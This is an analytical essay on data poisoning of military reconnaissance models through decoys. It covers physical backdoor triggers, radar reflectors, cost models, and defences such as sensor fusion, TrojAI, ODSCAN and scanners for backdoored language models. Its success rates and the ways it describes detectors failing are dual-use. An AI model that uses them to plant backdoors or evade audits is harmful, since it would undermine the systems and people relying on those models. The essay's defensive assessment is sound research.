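In 2023, less than $60 would have bought web domains hosting about 40,800 of LAION-400M's pictures. No army could get that many pictures of its equipment into an enemy's training data for $60. But civilian researchers also found that an attacker needs no access to the developer's computers, and that a small number of poisoned items can be enough. Each finding depends on some feature of the web or of the experiment behind it, and reconnaissance collection shares only some of those features.

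### Access to the scene but not to the label

An attacker can poison a dataset by buying expired domains, without inside help, because developers collect data from sources they do not control. Armies do the same, but while a developer can leave out a website they distrust, a reconnaissance agency cannot stop photographing an enemy's airfields. The observed force can therefore add material to the agency's archive without breaking into it or recruiting anyone.

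However, the collecting side writes the labels, which limits what a model can learn from a decoy. If a labeller mistakes a wooden rocket launcher for a real one, the model learns that similar objects are launchers and will probably keep reporting decoys as launchers. It would learn to overlook real launchers only if a labeller mistook real launchers for something else. In many published experiments, researchers avoid this obstacle by writing the false labels themselves.

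### Rare objects and repeated losses

In the Nightshade experiments, poisoned pictures competed only with clean pictures of the same concept. This should hold for military data too. Armies own far more trucks than rocket launchers, and a training set may contain only a few pictures of a new weapon, so a handful of false examples could make up a large part of such a class.

But a rare and dangerous weapon also attracts more attention. An analyst may check a suspected launcher against other intelligence but only glance at a common truck. So although corrupting the data on rare weapons takes the fewest false examples, the labeller may also be most likely to catch those examples. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

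The inclusion model also carries over, because it is only arithmetic: every loss between placement and training raises the cost. For a photograph of a decoy, the inclusion probability might look like this:

*P*(include) = *P*(selected) × *P*(mislabelled | selected) × *P*(passes checks | selected, mislabelled)

The first factor is the chance that someone picks the photograph for labelling, which may be small because archives hold far more pictures than anyone labels. The second is the chance that the labeller mistakes the decoy for the real thing, and the last is the chance that reviewers agree. If each were 20%, the product would be 0.8%, and it would take 125 photographs on average to get one false example into the training set. A better decoy is more likely to fool the labeller and the reviewers, but the force has little influence over which pictures people select. The 0.13% that Graf and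 colleagues measured for web comments doesn't apply here because it describes comment sections and text filters.

### Computed changes to pixels

An artist who uses Nightshade alters the image file directly. An observed force cannot do that, so it would have to paint the computed pattern on a real object and hope that it still worked despite the effects of distance, angle, light and the sensor.

*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows how much depends on the exact file. The attacker wanted a model to misclassify one particular car from any angle. Using ten photographs of the car, the attacker made small changes to 1% of the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes. The changes pushed the model's parameters in the same direction as mislabelled photographs of the car would, and about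 as strongly. The trained model misclassified new photographs of the car 90% of the time. On a 100-class selection from ImageNet, with 0.5% of the pictures altered, the rate was 56%.

The researchers used a real car, but their poison was still digital. When they applied JPEG compression to the training pictures, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 0.07%. The model's ordinary accuracy also fell, from 92% to 84%, so a developer would not compress pictures this heavily without a reason. Still, a painted pattern filmed from a drone would probably change at least as much as a compressed file.

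RAND, an American research organisation that works for the Pentagon, has tested patterns in front of a real camera. For *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) printed colourful patches meant to stop a detector that was already trained from recognising a vehicle, which is evasion rather than poisoning. They attached patches to a Jeep, laid others along its route and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the three detectors they tested.

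Patches pasted into digital pictures reduced detection almost to zero. Printed patches interfered with the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera no longer recorded the pattern clearly. The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work from realistic distances. A poisoning pattern would face the same limit, since a model cannot learn from detail that the camera does not record.

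Computed changes to sound are fragile too. Zhang and colleagues at RAND used a published method to add faint noise to voice recordings so that software would transcribe a false phrase. This worked on files, but the effect disappeared when they played a recording into a microphone and transmitted it by radio. Reducing the sampling rate by 10%, a much cruder change, cut the accuracy of speaker-identification software from 82% to 32%, while the computed noise cut it only to 70%. Newer methods work through the air, though mostly in quiet laboratories with the loudspeaker and microphone side by side.

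### Ordinary objects as triggers

A backdoor's trigger can be any object that a camera records clearly, rather than a computed pixel pattern. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested this on face recognition. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, most showing one of seven triggers: sunglasses, a bandana, white tape, coloured stickers, earrings or one of two temporary tattoos. They labelled the pictures containing a chosen trigger with one person's name, whoever was in them, and used them to fine-tune three existing models.

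With 25% of the training data poisoned, six of the seven triggers made the models give the false name at least 94% of the time, apart from white tape on one model, where the rate was 81%. Earrings, the seventh trigger, worked only 58% to 85% of the time because the models mostly use the centre of the face. In a smaller test with nine classes of objects, a yellow sticker worked more than 90% of the time with 10% of the data poisoned. The triggers kept working when the researchers blurred or compressed the test pictures.

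Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, used a T-shirt that cost about $3.50 to hide its wearer from detectors. They filmed volunteers and drew boxes around everyone in the training frames except the person wearing the shirt. In most of the 19 test videos, which had about 11,800 frames in total, the detectors missed the wearer all or nearly all of the time. Distance and lighting mattered most, because they determine how clearly the camera records the shirt's logo. False annotations were not enough for Faster R-CNN, a common detector that the RAND team also used for its drone test. Ma and colleagues also had to interfere with its training procedure, which a force that only arranges a scene cannot do.

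These experiments show that a cheap object can work as a trigger at short range, but the researchers wrote the false labels themselves. The results therefore do not show that someone could plant the backdoor by wearing the object in front of an enemy's camera. An honest annotator would draw a box around a person in a blue T-shirt. The poisoned shares of 10% and 25% in the Wenger experiments are also far larger than those in the experiments on web-scale datasets.

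An attacker may not need a camera to plant such a backdoor. Wenger and colleagues edited sunglasses and bandanas into clean photographs, trained models on the results, and found that people wearing the real objects set off the backdoor about as well as the edited images did. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a similar result for lane-detection software, in which real traffic cones activated a backdoor planted with edited pictures. The cost of poisoning web data could therefore apply to part of an attack on a military detector first trained on web photographs, provided that the backdoor survived later training and the trigger was recognisable from above.

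### Poisoned overhead and radar images

*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes early experiments in which backdoors worked well on satellite pictures of land use and road quality. The researchers altered the files digitally and changed the labels.

*Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack closer to what an observed force could carry out. The researchers trained a classifier to detect buildings in satellite pictures of Shanghai. They added patches only to pictures without buildings and kept the correct label, "no building", so that the classifier would associate the patch with empty ground and overlook a building with a patch on its roof. They inserted the patches digitally, but to imitate real sheets of material, they used software to keep the patches out of the sea and, in the test pictures, within the outline of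 a roof.

The experiments used two designs, one computed directly to fool a similar classifier and the other generated by a neural network. The table shows the poisoned classifier's accuracy on patched test pictures as a percentage of its normal accuracy, so a low number means a successful attack.

| Share of training pictures poisoned | Computed patch | Generated patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101% | 89% |
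| 10% | 99% | 99% |
| 15% | 97% | 99% |
| 30% | 97% | 96% |

Lanier and colleagues call the attack very weak. The best result, a loss of 11%, came from the smallest amount of poison and did not recur with larger amounts, so it may have been due to chance. They suggest that the classifier may not have been accurate enough to attack this way, or that the patches varied too much between pictures. They also suggest that the classifier ignored the patches because the absence of buildings already explained the label.

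That last explanation, if correct, would be the most serious problem for shaping collection. When the labels are true, a model can learn the right answer from the rest of the picture, so using the patch does little to reduce its training error. Clean-label attacks usually get around this with computed pixel changes, which an observed force can't make in the enemy's files. One experiment on one city can't rule out that a better design would work, but this attack failed even though the patches didn't have to be photographed by a real camera.

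Paint has little effect on radar satellites, because synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from the echoes that a moving sensor receives. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) explains that an adversary has to place reflecting objects near the target instead. Zhang and colleagues at RAND simulated corner reflectors, three-sided metal shapes that send a radar pulse back towards its source. A reflector one foot wide can look as bright as a surface of 500 square metres. Adding one to the centre of each vehicle lowered a detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100, while placing them at random in the scene had no effect.

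The researchers then retrained the detector on correctly labeled pictures that contained reflectors, and its score returned to 56. A force that routinely put reflectors on its vehicles might therefore train the enemy's model to ignore the reflectors.

The shape and surface of a reflector also matter. A Chinese review of attacks on radar recognition, *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, lists a success rate of 12.2% for adding an ordinary corner reflector and 85.6% after its surface roughness was changed. Both figures are for evasion, and a force would presumably need to know a good deal about the enemy's radar and software to achieve the higher rate.

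The closest experiment to physical poisoning of a radar model took place indoors. Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, attacked a short-range radar system that recognises six hand movements, such as pushing and pulling. The trigger was a piece of aluminium two inches square, which a person can hide under clothing. The researchers used a simulator to find the best place on the body for the metal. They also worked out which of the 32 radar frames in each movement most affected the system's decision, and replaced only those with poisoned frames. They report a high success rate.

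The metal costs almost nothing, but the attack also depends on the system's operator accepting labelled recordings from outsiders, and on the attacker knowing the model's design well enough to train a copy. A satellite agency gives an enemy neither advantage. The people in the experiment were also within about two and a half metres of the radar.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which real objects, photographed from the air and labelled by people who did not know about the attack, corrupted a model. All the evidence on military poisoning leaves out at least one of these steps.

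### No list and little feedback

A buyer of expired domains can read the whole dataset list, including captions, before spending any money. Governments do not publish such a list for reconnaissance data. Knowing the collection schedule matters less than the Wikipedia experiments might suggest, because a decoy left in a field for months will appear in many satellite pictures whatever the schedule. The more serious problem is that the force using the decoy cannot tell which of those pictures someone will label, or how the enemy will train the model.

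In one small test, evasion worked nearly as well when the attacker knew little about the enemy's model. Zhang and colleagues at RAND trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10 and then attacked it. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier reduced its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one who knew neither its training data nor its design reduced it to 18%. The researchers warn that CIFAR-10's pictures are very uniform, which may have made the attacker's guesses unusually good.

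Poisoning can be more sensitive to training details. Chen and colleagues computed their changes assuming that the developer would use data augmentation, a routine step that adds randomly altered copies of each picture to the training data. When the developer skipped that step, the success rate fell from 90% to 34%. An attacker who did not know whether the developer would use augmentation could prepare for training without it and get 63% or 79%, depending on what the developer did, but would give up the chance of 90%.

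Attackers on the web can also learn from failure by running a public filter on their own pictures, training a small model at home and questioning the finished chatbot. Designers of physical triggers rely on this kind of testing. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers photographed a trigger in many real settings, found where it performed badly and added more training pictures from those settings. Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, matched the trigger's size to each object and adapted the training so that the detector would recognise the trigger despite changes in distance and light.

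An army rarely gets such information. It may notice that the enemy fired at a decoy, but a person could have chosen the target without any model. Any effect on a model would appear only after the enemy had labelled the pictures and retrained, perhaps months later. Each new attempt would require more objects and time, so a force cannot make up for a low inclusion probability by trying ten thousand times.

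### What a picture of a decoy might cost

A web server can deliver thousands of different pictures at no extra cost, whereas someone has to build a decoy, transport it and set it up. But each decoy can appear in many pictures, so the cost of one training item is

*c* = *D* / (*N* × *p*)

*D* is the price of the decoy, *N* is the number of pictures the enemy takes of it, and *p* is the inclusion probability. Metinvest said its decoy howitzer cost less than $1,000, so *D* can be $1,000. The values of *N* and *p* below are assumptions, because no government publishes them.

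| Decoy price | Pictures taken (assumed) | Inclusion probability (assumed) | Expected training items per decoy | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | $10 |
| $1,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | $100,000 |
| $10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 | $10,000 |
| $100,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 | $100,000 |

The last two rows use the price range Inflatech gave for its inflatable weapons. For a $1,000 decoy howitzer, the cost per item ranges from $10 to $100,000, depending on two numbers that nobody outside the enemy's organisation knows. The decoy's price is the only input with a source, and it affects the cost per item less than the other inputs do.

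Even $10 is about a hundred times the roughly ten cents that Carlini and colleagues would have paid for a LAION picture with a suitable caption. The comparison also understates the decoy's full cost, because Metinvest's price covers only the object itself.

The total cost depends on how many items an attack needs, which is unknown for this kind of model. If 250 items were enough, as 250 documents were in the language-model result, they would cost $250,000 at $1,000 each. Lanier and colleagues poisoned up to 30% of about 3,650 training pictures, or roughly 1,100, and achieved almost nothing.

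### Related views and decoys already paid for

Video of a decoy lowers the cost per useful training item much less than the number of frames suggests. A $1,000 decoy would have to supply 10,000 training items to bring the cost down to ten cents each, and a drone filming at 30 frames a second records that many frames in less than six minutes. But the frames would show the same object on the same ground in the same light. A model learns much less from them than from 10,000 different scenes, so developers often keep only a few frames from each video.

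Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which people from the same household give similar answers. It estimates how many independent observations a group of related ones is worth:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of related items and *ρ* is their similarity, from 0 for unrelated items to 1 for identical ones. If *ρ* is 0.1, which is also an assumption, 10,000 frames are worth about ten independent pictures. The decoy then costs about $100 per independent picture, and further filming hardly changes that. The formula is only a rough guide to how a model learns, but it shows why the number of frames is a poor measure of the amount of poison.

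The RAND researchers assumed that errors in different frames were unrelated. On that assumption, they estimated that a detector would still find a vehicle every 3.3 seconds even if a patch hid it in 99% of frames. But a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the detector might miss the vehicle for much longer. Similarity between frames therefore makes hiding a vehicle easier, even though it makes poisoning more expensive.

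How much repetition matters also depends on the attacker's aim. A backdoor needs the same trigger every time, preferably against different backgrounds, and Lanier and colleagues suspected that small variations in their patch had spoiled the effect. An attacker who wants to distort how a model represents a whole class of weapon needs varied objects as well as varied backgrounds. Moving a decoy to a new place provides a new background and requires only a crew and some fuel.

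The calculation can also overstate the cost of poisoning, because armies already build decoys for other reasons. Ukraine's wooden HIMARS launchers were worth their cost once they drew expensive cruise missiles. If Russia also saved the drone video and labelled the decoys as launchers, Ukraine would have paid almost nothing extra for the false training data. In that case *D* includes only the extra spending on poisoning, which may be close to zero.

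An army that gets its poisoned data this way has little control over it. The army chooses the type, number and position of its decoys to attract fire, and a decoy that succeeds is soon destroyed, so it supplies no more pictures. The wreckage may also show analysts that the target was made of wood. If they then correct the labels, the pictures will help the enemy. A note in the RAND report makes the similar point that decoys could give the defender a set of deceptive examples to train on immediately.

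### A cheap weapon or an impractical one

Military writers disagree about whether poisoning is worth doing. Major Aaron Conti, an army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison the models of rivals such as China and Russia. The piece was published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy. Conti describes poisoning as cheap to carry out and expensive to detect and repair. It could also begin in peacetime, before the rival's system reaches the battlefield.

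Conti gives no cost figures and mostly favours methods other than the cheap ones from civilian research. He rates a compromised engineer on the other side as the surest route, though also the hardest and riskiest, and suggests placing agents in laboratories, contractors and data repositories. He mentions camouflage and decoys only as a supplement to manipulated data. Recruiting an insider requires access that a buyer of expired domains does not need, so the low price of those domains does not support Conti's claim. The claim also has little bearing on an army that only arranges what enemy sensors record.

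The article's argument about trust depends less on cost. Conti writes that commanders who doubt their targeting software may return to slower human analysis, even if the software still works fairly well. A rival might create that doubt with a few visible successes, or just by making people suspect that the data are bad. But ordinary decoys can also make commanders doubt what their software reports, without changing any model.

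The best-known skeptics, researchers at RAND, conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic papers imply. They argue that the attacker needs too much knowledge, that computed patterns have to be impractically large, and that simpler methods often work better. They also argue that a defender can combine cameras, radar and intercepted signals, and can retrain a model after discovering the attack.

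They studied evasion and left decoys to future work, so their conclusion does not settle the question of poisoning. Their finding about distance applies to computed patterns, not to a full-size wooden howitzer built to look right from the air. Their argument about combining sensors applies more directly. A decoy that has to fool a radar and a heat sensor as well as a camera will cost more than $1,000, and labellers who can compare the recordings are less likely to make a mistake. Retraining helps only if the labellers have recognised the decoys.

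*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), a more recent paper, points out that academic attacks on AI often ignore operational conditions and may fail outside the laboratory. According to the paper, ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are more practical if the attacker can get into the network. Conti also expects the best results from people with access. Neither source offers much support for building decoys specifically to poison a model. On present evidence, poisoning is more plausible as a by-product of decoys that an army would have built anyway.

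## Which findings about detection apply to military collection

Pictures of an army's decoys may get into an enemy's training data without the army trying, but they do lasting harm only if the enemy fails to notice them. Civilian developers look for poisoned data by checking whether a file has changed, waiting for other people to correct it, comparing sources, or searching for items that resemble known poison. They can also examine a finished model for a backdoor. An agency that owns its sensors can do all of this. But researchers designed most of these methods to catch false files, so the methods may miss a genuine photograph of a wooden rocket launcher.

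| Civilian defence | Nearest military equivalent | Would it expose a decoy? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each file with a published hash | Hash and sign each image at the sensor | No, because the image is authentic |
| Copy pages in random order | Observe at irregular times | Rarely, because a decoy can stay in place |
| Hold each copy until editors have reviewed it | Wait for later evidence before training | Yes, if the truth comes out |
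| Accept only items found on many websites | Compare cameras, radar and heat sensors | Yes, if the decoy imitates only some of the real object's properties |
| Train a detector on known poison | Train a detector on known decoys | Only if the new decoy resembles the old ones |
| Discard low-quality items | Discard blurred or cloudy images | No, because a good decoy is easy to see |

### Authentic pictures of false objects

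A camera can compute a hash as it takes a picture and sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can later confirm that the file has not changed. Hershkovitz writes that such signatures give firmer guarantees than statistical filters but depend on a trustworthy source. In reconnaissance, a trustworthy sensor may still record a deceptive scene.

Signing still protects against someone who swaps files in the archive, and a military would lose fewer usable pictures to it than a web developer would. On the web, strict hash checks also discard many pictures that have changed harmlessly. An agency's own archive should hardly change, so few pictures would fail the check and the agency could investigate every mismatch. For commercial satellite pictures, the agency would need a hash the supplier computed at capture, not one computed on delivery.

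Records of where each picture came from are more useful against decoys. Hershkovitz recommends tracking each item's source, every processing step and everyone who handled it. If soldiers later discover that a launcher at certain coordinates was plywood, an agency with such records can find every picture of it, correct the labels and list the models trained on those pictures.

### Irregular passes and later evidence

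Observing at irregular times would force a deceiver to keep up the deception all day, much as copying Wikipedia's articles in random order would force an attacker to keep one up for longer. Satellites pass overhead at predictable times, but drones and aircraft can fly at unpredictable times, and a large group of satellites leaves only short gaps between passes. Suppose a force has to leave a missile in the open for two hours a day, and a sensor that works day and night observes the area once a day at a random time. The chance that the sensor misses the missile every day for 30 days is (22/24)³⁰, or about 7%.

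More frequent satellite passes help against concealment like India's at Pokhran. They help less against a decoy launcher that stands in a field all month, because each pass adds another picture of it. But an analyst comparing a month of pictures may notice that the launcher never moves and that no vehicle tracks lead to it.

The holding period proposed for Wikipedia applies better to military collection. An agency could keep recent pictures out of training until other evidence confirmed what they showed. Sometimes the deceiving country provides that evidence itself, as Ukraine did when it disclosed its wooden HIMARS launchers within weeks and India did when it announced its nuclear tests. But Wikipedia's editors look for vandalism every day, whereas a decoy that no missile hits may stay mislabeled permanently.

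Waiting also makes a model less useful. In a war like Ukraine's, a model trained only on pictures six months old would miss the latest equipment and deceptions. An agency that can't wait could train on recent pictures immediately and retrain when it corrects their labels. Retraining this way is possible only if the agency has kept good records.

### Agreement among sensors

Accepting only pictures that appear on many websites, as Carlini and colleagues suggested, works only if different people control the sites. The Pravda sites, for instance, would count as one source.

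Sensors also need to differ in what they measure. Three cameras that photograph a painted howitzer all record the same paint. A thermal sensor records heat, which a gun gives off after firing and a wooden copy does not. A radar image depends on shape and material, so plywood looks different from steel unless the builder adds metal. Multispectral cameras divide light into bands, some invisible to people, and can distinguish materials that look alike in an ordinary photograph, such as green paint and leaves.

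The chance that a decoy passes all three checks is

*P*(passes all) = *P*(camera) × *P*(thermal | camera) × *P*(radar | camera, thermal)

If a decoy fooled the camera's analysts half the time and each of the other two checks a fifth of the time, all independently, it would pass all three 2% of the time. But a builder who expects a thermal sensor can add a heat source, as Serbian troops did in 1999. The decoy's chance of fooling that sensor then rises towards 100%, and the sensor adds almost nothing to detection.

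Armies seldom publish how often their analysts mistake a decoy for the real thing when they have all three kinds of image, so it is uncertain how much comparing them helps. The market for heated and radar-reflecting decoys is indirect evidence that buyers expect decoys made to fool only a camera to fail. The people who label the training data also need to see the comparison. The workers who labelled xView drew boxes on single satellite photographs. If a contractor labels a military dataset the same way, a radar image that the labellers never see will not prevent a wrong label.

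### Decoys that nobody has found

LightShed's developers could make as many examples of Nightshade's poison as they wanted, but an army cannot produce its enemy's decoys on demand. It can photograph captured decoys, build copies or buy commercial ones, but it has to guess at designs it has not seen.

The examples it does have are also a biased sample, because they come from decoys that failed or that the enemy chose to reveal. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 pictures labelled as launchers, 100 of them show decoys, and analysts have identified 40. A detector trained to separate decoys from launchers would learn from those 40 as decoys, but from the other 60 as real launchers. The better a decoy is, the more likely it is to be among those 60. LightShed did not have this problem, because its developers knew which pictures they had altered.

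Developers can also look for unusual items without examples of the poison. Hershkovitz describes methods that group similar items and flag any item that is far from every group or whose label differs from those of its nearest neighbours. These methods are fast and catch crude mislabelling. But a newly introduced weapon is also unusual, so an agency that discarded every outlier would lose the pictures it most needed. A convincing decoy looks like the common class it imitates, so these methods would miss it.

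Hershkovitz concludes that at realistic levels of poisoning, many of the best detectors do little better than chance. The only source cited for this is a study of AI code generators, so it may not hold for satellite pictures. Quality filters offer even less protection, because they don't check whether the content is true. A military filter that rejects cloudy or blurred pictures would keep a sharp picture of a decoy in an open field.

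### Small archives and few confirmed objects

A military dataset is often small enough for people to check. At ten seconds an object, one reviewer could check xView's million labelled objects in about a year and a half of full-time work. At the same rate, the 413 million pictures in LAION-400M would take more than 570 years. The agency also knows its sensor's height, angle and resolution, so a reviewer can measure an object and its shadow and notice, for example, that a launcher is a metre too short. LAION's volunteers had no way to measure the objects in their pictures.

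Review works less well when every reviewer sees the same picture, because they may all make the same mistake. Evidence from the ground is better, but Hershkovitz argues that space-based reconnaissance has no easy way to get it, so a poisoned satellite classifier might run unchecked for months. The argument is most convincing for objects in orbit and for bases in a closed country at peace. In a war, soldiers can confirm labels when they overrun positions and examine wreckage. Labels are therefore hardest to confirm in peacetime, when Conti proposes that poisoning should begin.

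An ordinary accuracy test can miss the problem too. If an agency draws its training and test pictures from the same archive, both sets will contain mislabelled decoys, and a model that labels a wooden decoy as a real launcher will be marked correct. The agency needs a separate test set of objects that someone has identified on the ground.

For rare weapons, such a set will be small. If a model makes no mistakes on *n* independent objects, the highest error rate still consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

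1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 decoys, this is nearly 10%. Three hundred pictures of the same 30 decoys would hardly improve it, because the pictures are not independent.

Repetition also affects a defence that Hershkovitz lists, in which a developer trains several models on different parts of the data and combines their answers by vote. Suppose an agency trains 50 models and has 100 pictures of one decoy. Dividing the pictures at random would put the decoy in the training data of about 43 models, whereas keeping all pictures of the same object together would limit its influence to one vote. Military archives record where and when each picture was taken, so this grouping is much easier than with web data. But each model then learns from only about a fiftieth of the data, and there may be too few real launchers to supply examples to all 50.

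Secrecy has drawbacks, but it denies the enemy feedback, and a 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute recommends concealing how the military collects its data. The article also advises developers to collect data themselves or buy it from trusted vendors, and to avoid using one dataset for several projects, so that a single poisoned set cannot affect them all. But separate datasets would leave each project with even fewer views of rare weapons, and collecting data directly doesn't help if the enemy arranges the scene.

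Secrecy prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes. Carlini and colleagues found the weaknesses in LAION's lists because anyone could download the lists, and independent researchers exposed the limits of Glaze. Only people with clearances can check a classified dataset, and some of them may have built it.

### What an audit of the trained model can find

An agency that buys a finished model, or starts from one that others trained on web photographs, may be able to inspect only the model and not its training data. Most such audits search for backdoors, which are activated by a hidden trigger. A model that learned from mislabelled decoys has no such trigger, only a "launcher" category that is too broad. Audits are therefore less useful against decoys than against poisoned web data, compromised vendors and deliberate triggers, such as a marking on a vehicle's roof.

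The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a competition on such audits called TrojAI. Teams wrote programs to tell backdoored models from clean ones, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger, which takes more computing but was arguably more successful.

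The result closest to reconnaissance concerns object detectors. A scanner called ODSCAN places a patch near objects of one class and keeps changing it to make the detector report another class. A patch that works very reliably suggests a backdoor, but clean detectors have weaknesses too, and some patches fool them more than half the time. On 594 detectors, 290 of them backdoored, ODSCAN was right 94% of the time on average, compared with 61% for older scanners adapted from image classification.

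About half the models in that test had backdoors, which is far more than an agency should expect. If 10 of 1,000 models had backdoors, and the scanner misclassified 6% of the backdoored models and 6% of the clean ones, it would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 59 clean models. Only about one in seven flagged models would have a backdoor. That may be acceptable if the agency can examine about 70 models more closely, but not if it discards every model the scanner flags.

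*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that no defender can find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something like a backdoor, and every model has countless harmless behaviours of this kind. ODSCAN's results suggest that the claim is too strong for simple triggers. A military defender can also guess the objective, since an enemy mostly wants its own weapons to go unseen or look like something else. xView has 60 classes, so a scanner that tried to turn every class into every other would have to test 3,540 combinations, or 295 if only five classes mattered to the enemy.

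A reconstruction of a trigger is more useful if an analyst can recognise it. In a 2024 competition, researchers hid 16 backdoors in an image classifier, some triggered by ordinary objects. They showed 100 people each team's reconstructions and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. Using reconstructions from FEUD, a program that Reese and colleagues describe, 85% recognised a fork and 88% a sandwich, but only 3% recognised an apple, which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing. When the trigger was a texture over the whole picture, such as wood grain, between 5% and 27% chose correctly. An analyst might therefore recognise a fabric panel on a roof from its reconstruction but not a camouflage pattern.

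TrojAI's official tests also favoured strong backdoors. In one language-model round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and four teams got perfect scores. When the evaluators tried those teams' programs on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the worst result was about as good as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, though, weaker backdoors made little difference. Weaker backdoors could still be useful against military collection, because an army with hundreds of vehicles might be satisfied with a trigger that hid half of them.

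### Newer audits of language models

Several audits from 2026 apply to the language models that armed forces use to summarise reports and support decisions. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner prompts a model with the formatting markers of a chat message, and the model often responds with fragments of the poisoned data (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). The scanner then tests suspicious phrases from those fragments. If a phrase is a real trigger, the model attends to it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes much more predictable. Part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly.

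The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Epic28's *Sleeper agents* reports that the scanner found about 88% of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and has not been tested on models that process images.

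*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a less predictable backdoor, triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 passages that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The researchers did not run the rest of the scanner, but it would have had little relevant text to use.

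Other audits don't need the model's files. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed six language models their own answers as new prompts and watched for triggers to emerge. This happened in 2.16% of attempts, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Clean models produced two false alarms in 1,185 attempts. A tester can make many attempts, so the low rate is not a serious problem in itself. But neither method found anything in one of the six models, so a tester who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is clean.

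Defenders can also watch for triggers while a model is in use. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), all the methods tested could recognise inputs containing a simple trigger once the model had learned the backdoor well. When the trigger depended on the context, two established methods did little better than guessing, while the paper's new method was nearly perfect. The researchers planted these backdoors by fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether the method works as well on poison scattered through pretraining data.

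A clean model can look suspicious because it was trained differently. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's parameters. Its original test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained more slowly than the rest. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models. All the models were small, and for one family the threshold was based on a single clean example. Reese and colleagues likewise found that many TrojAI detectors were very sensitive to training settings. A military auditor who buys a model may not know those settings or have clean models from the same vendor for comparison.

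Finding a backdoor does not remove it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may keep part of the backdoor behaviour. Hershkovitz considers retraining on verified clean data the most reliable remedy, which requires an agency to find out which pictures were false.

### Military programmes and official guidance

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded two programmes on attacks against AI. DARPA's *GARD* describes the earlier one, which aimed to build defences against broad categories of attack rather than individual attacks. The programme produced public tools, including a testbed called Armory. Researchers can use Armory with a software toolbox that covers both poisoning and evasion, according to DARPA (2021).

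In public, though, officials mostly described GARD in terms of evasion. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes DARPA official Matt Turek on stickers that could make software mistake a tank for a school bus. DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office and asked for no further money for the programme in the 2025 budget.

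The newer programme, SABER, is building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has demonstrated the attacks it lists, which include data poisoning, in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) sets out a 24-month series of exercises against ground and air vehicles that can operate autonomously. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that language models are outside the programme's scope.

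Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, so the main results are probably still to come. The exercises test systems that developers have already built, so they could show whether a planted trigger works in the field, but not whether an enemy could have got it into the training data by arranging a scene.

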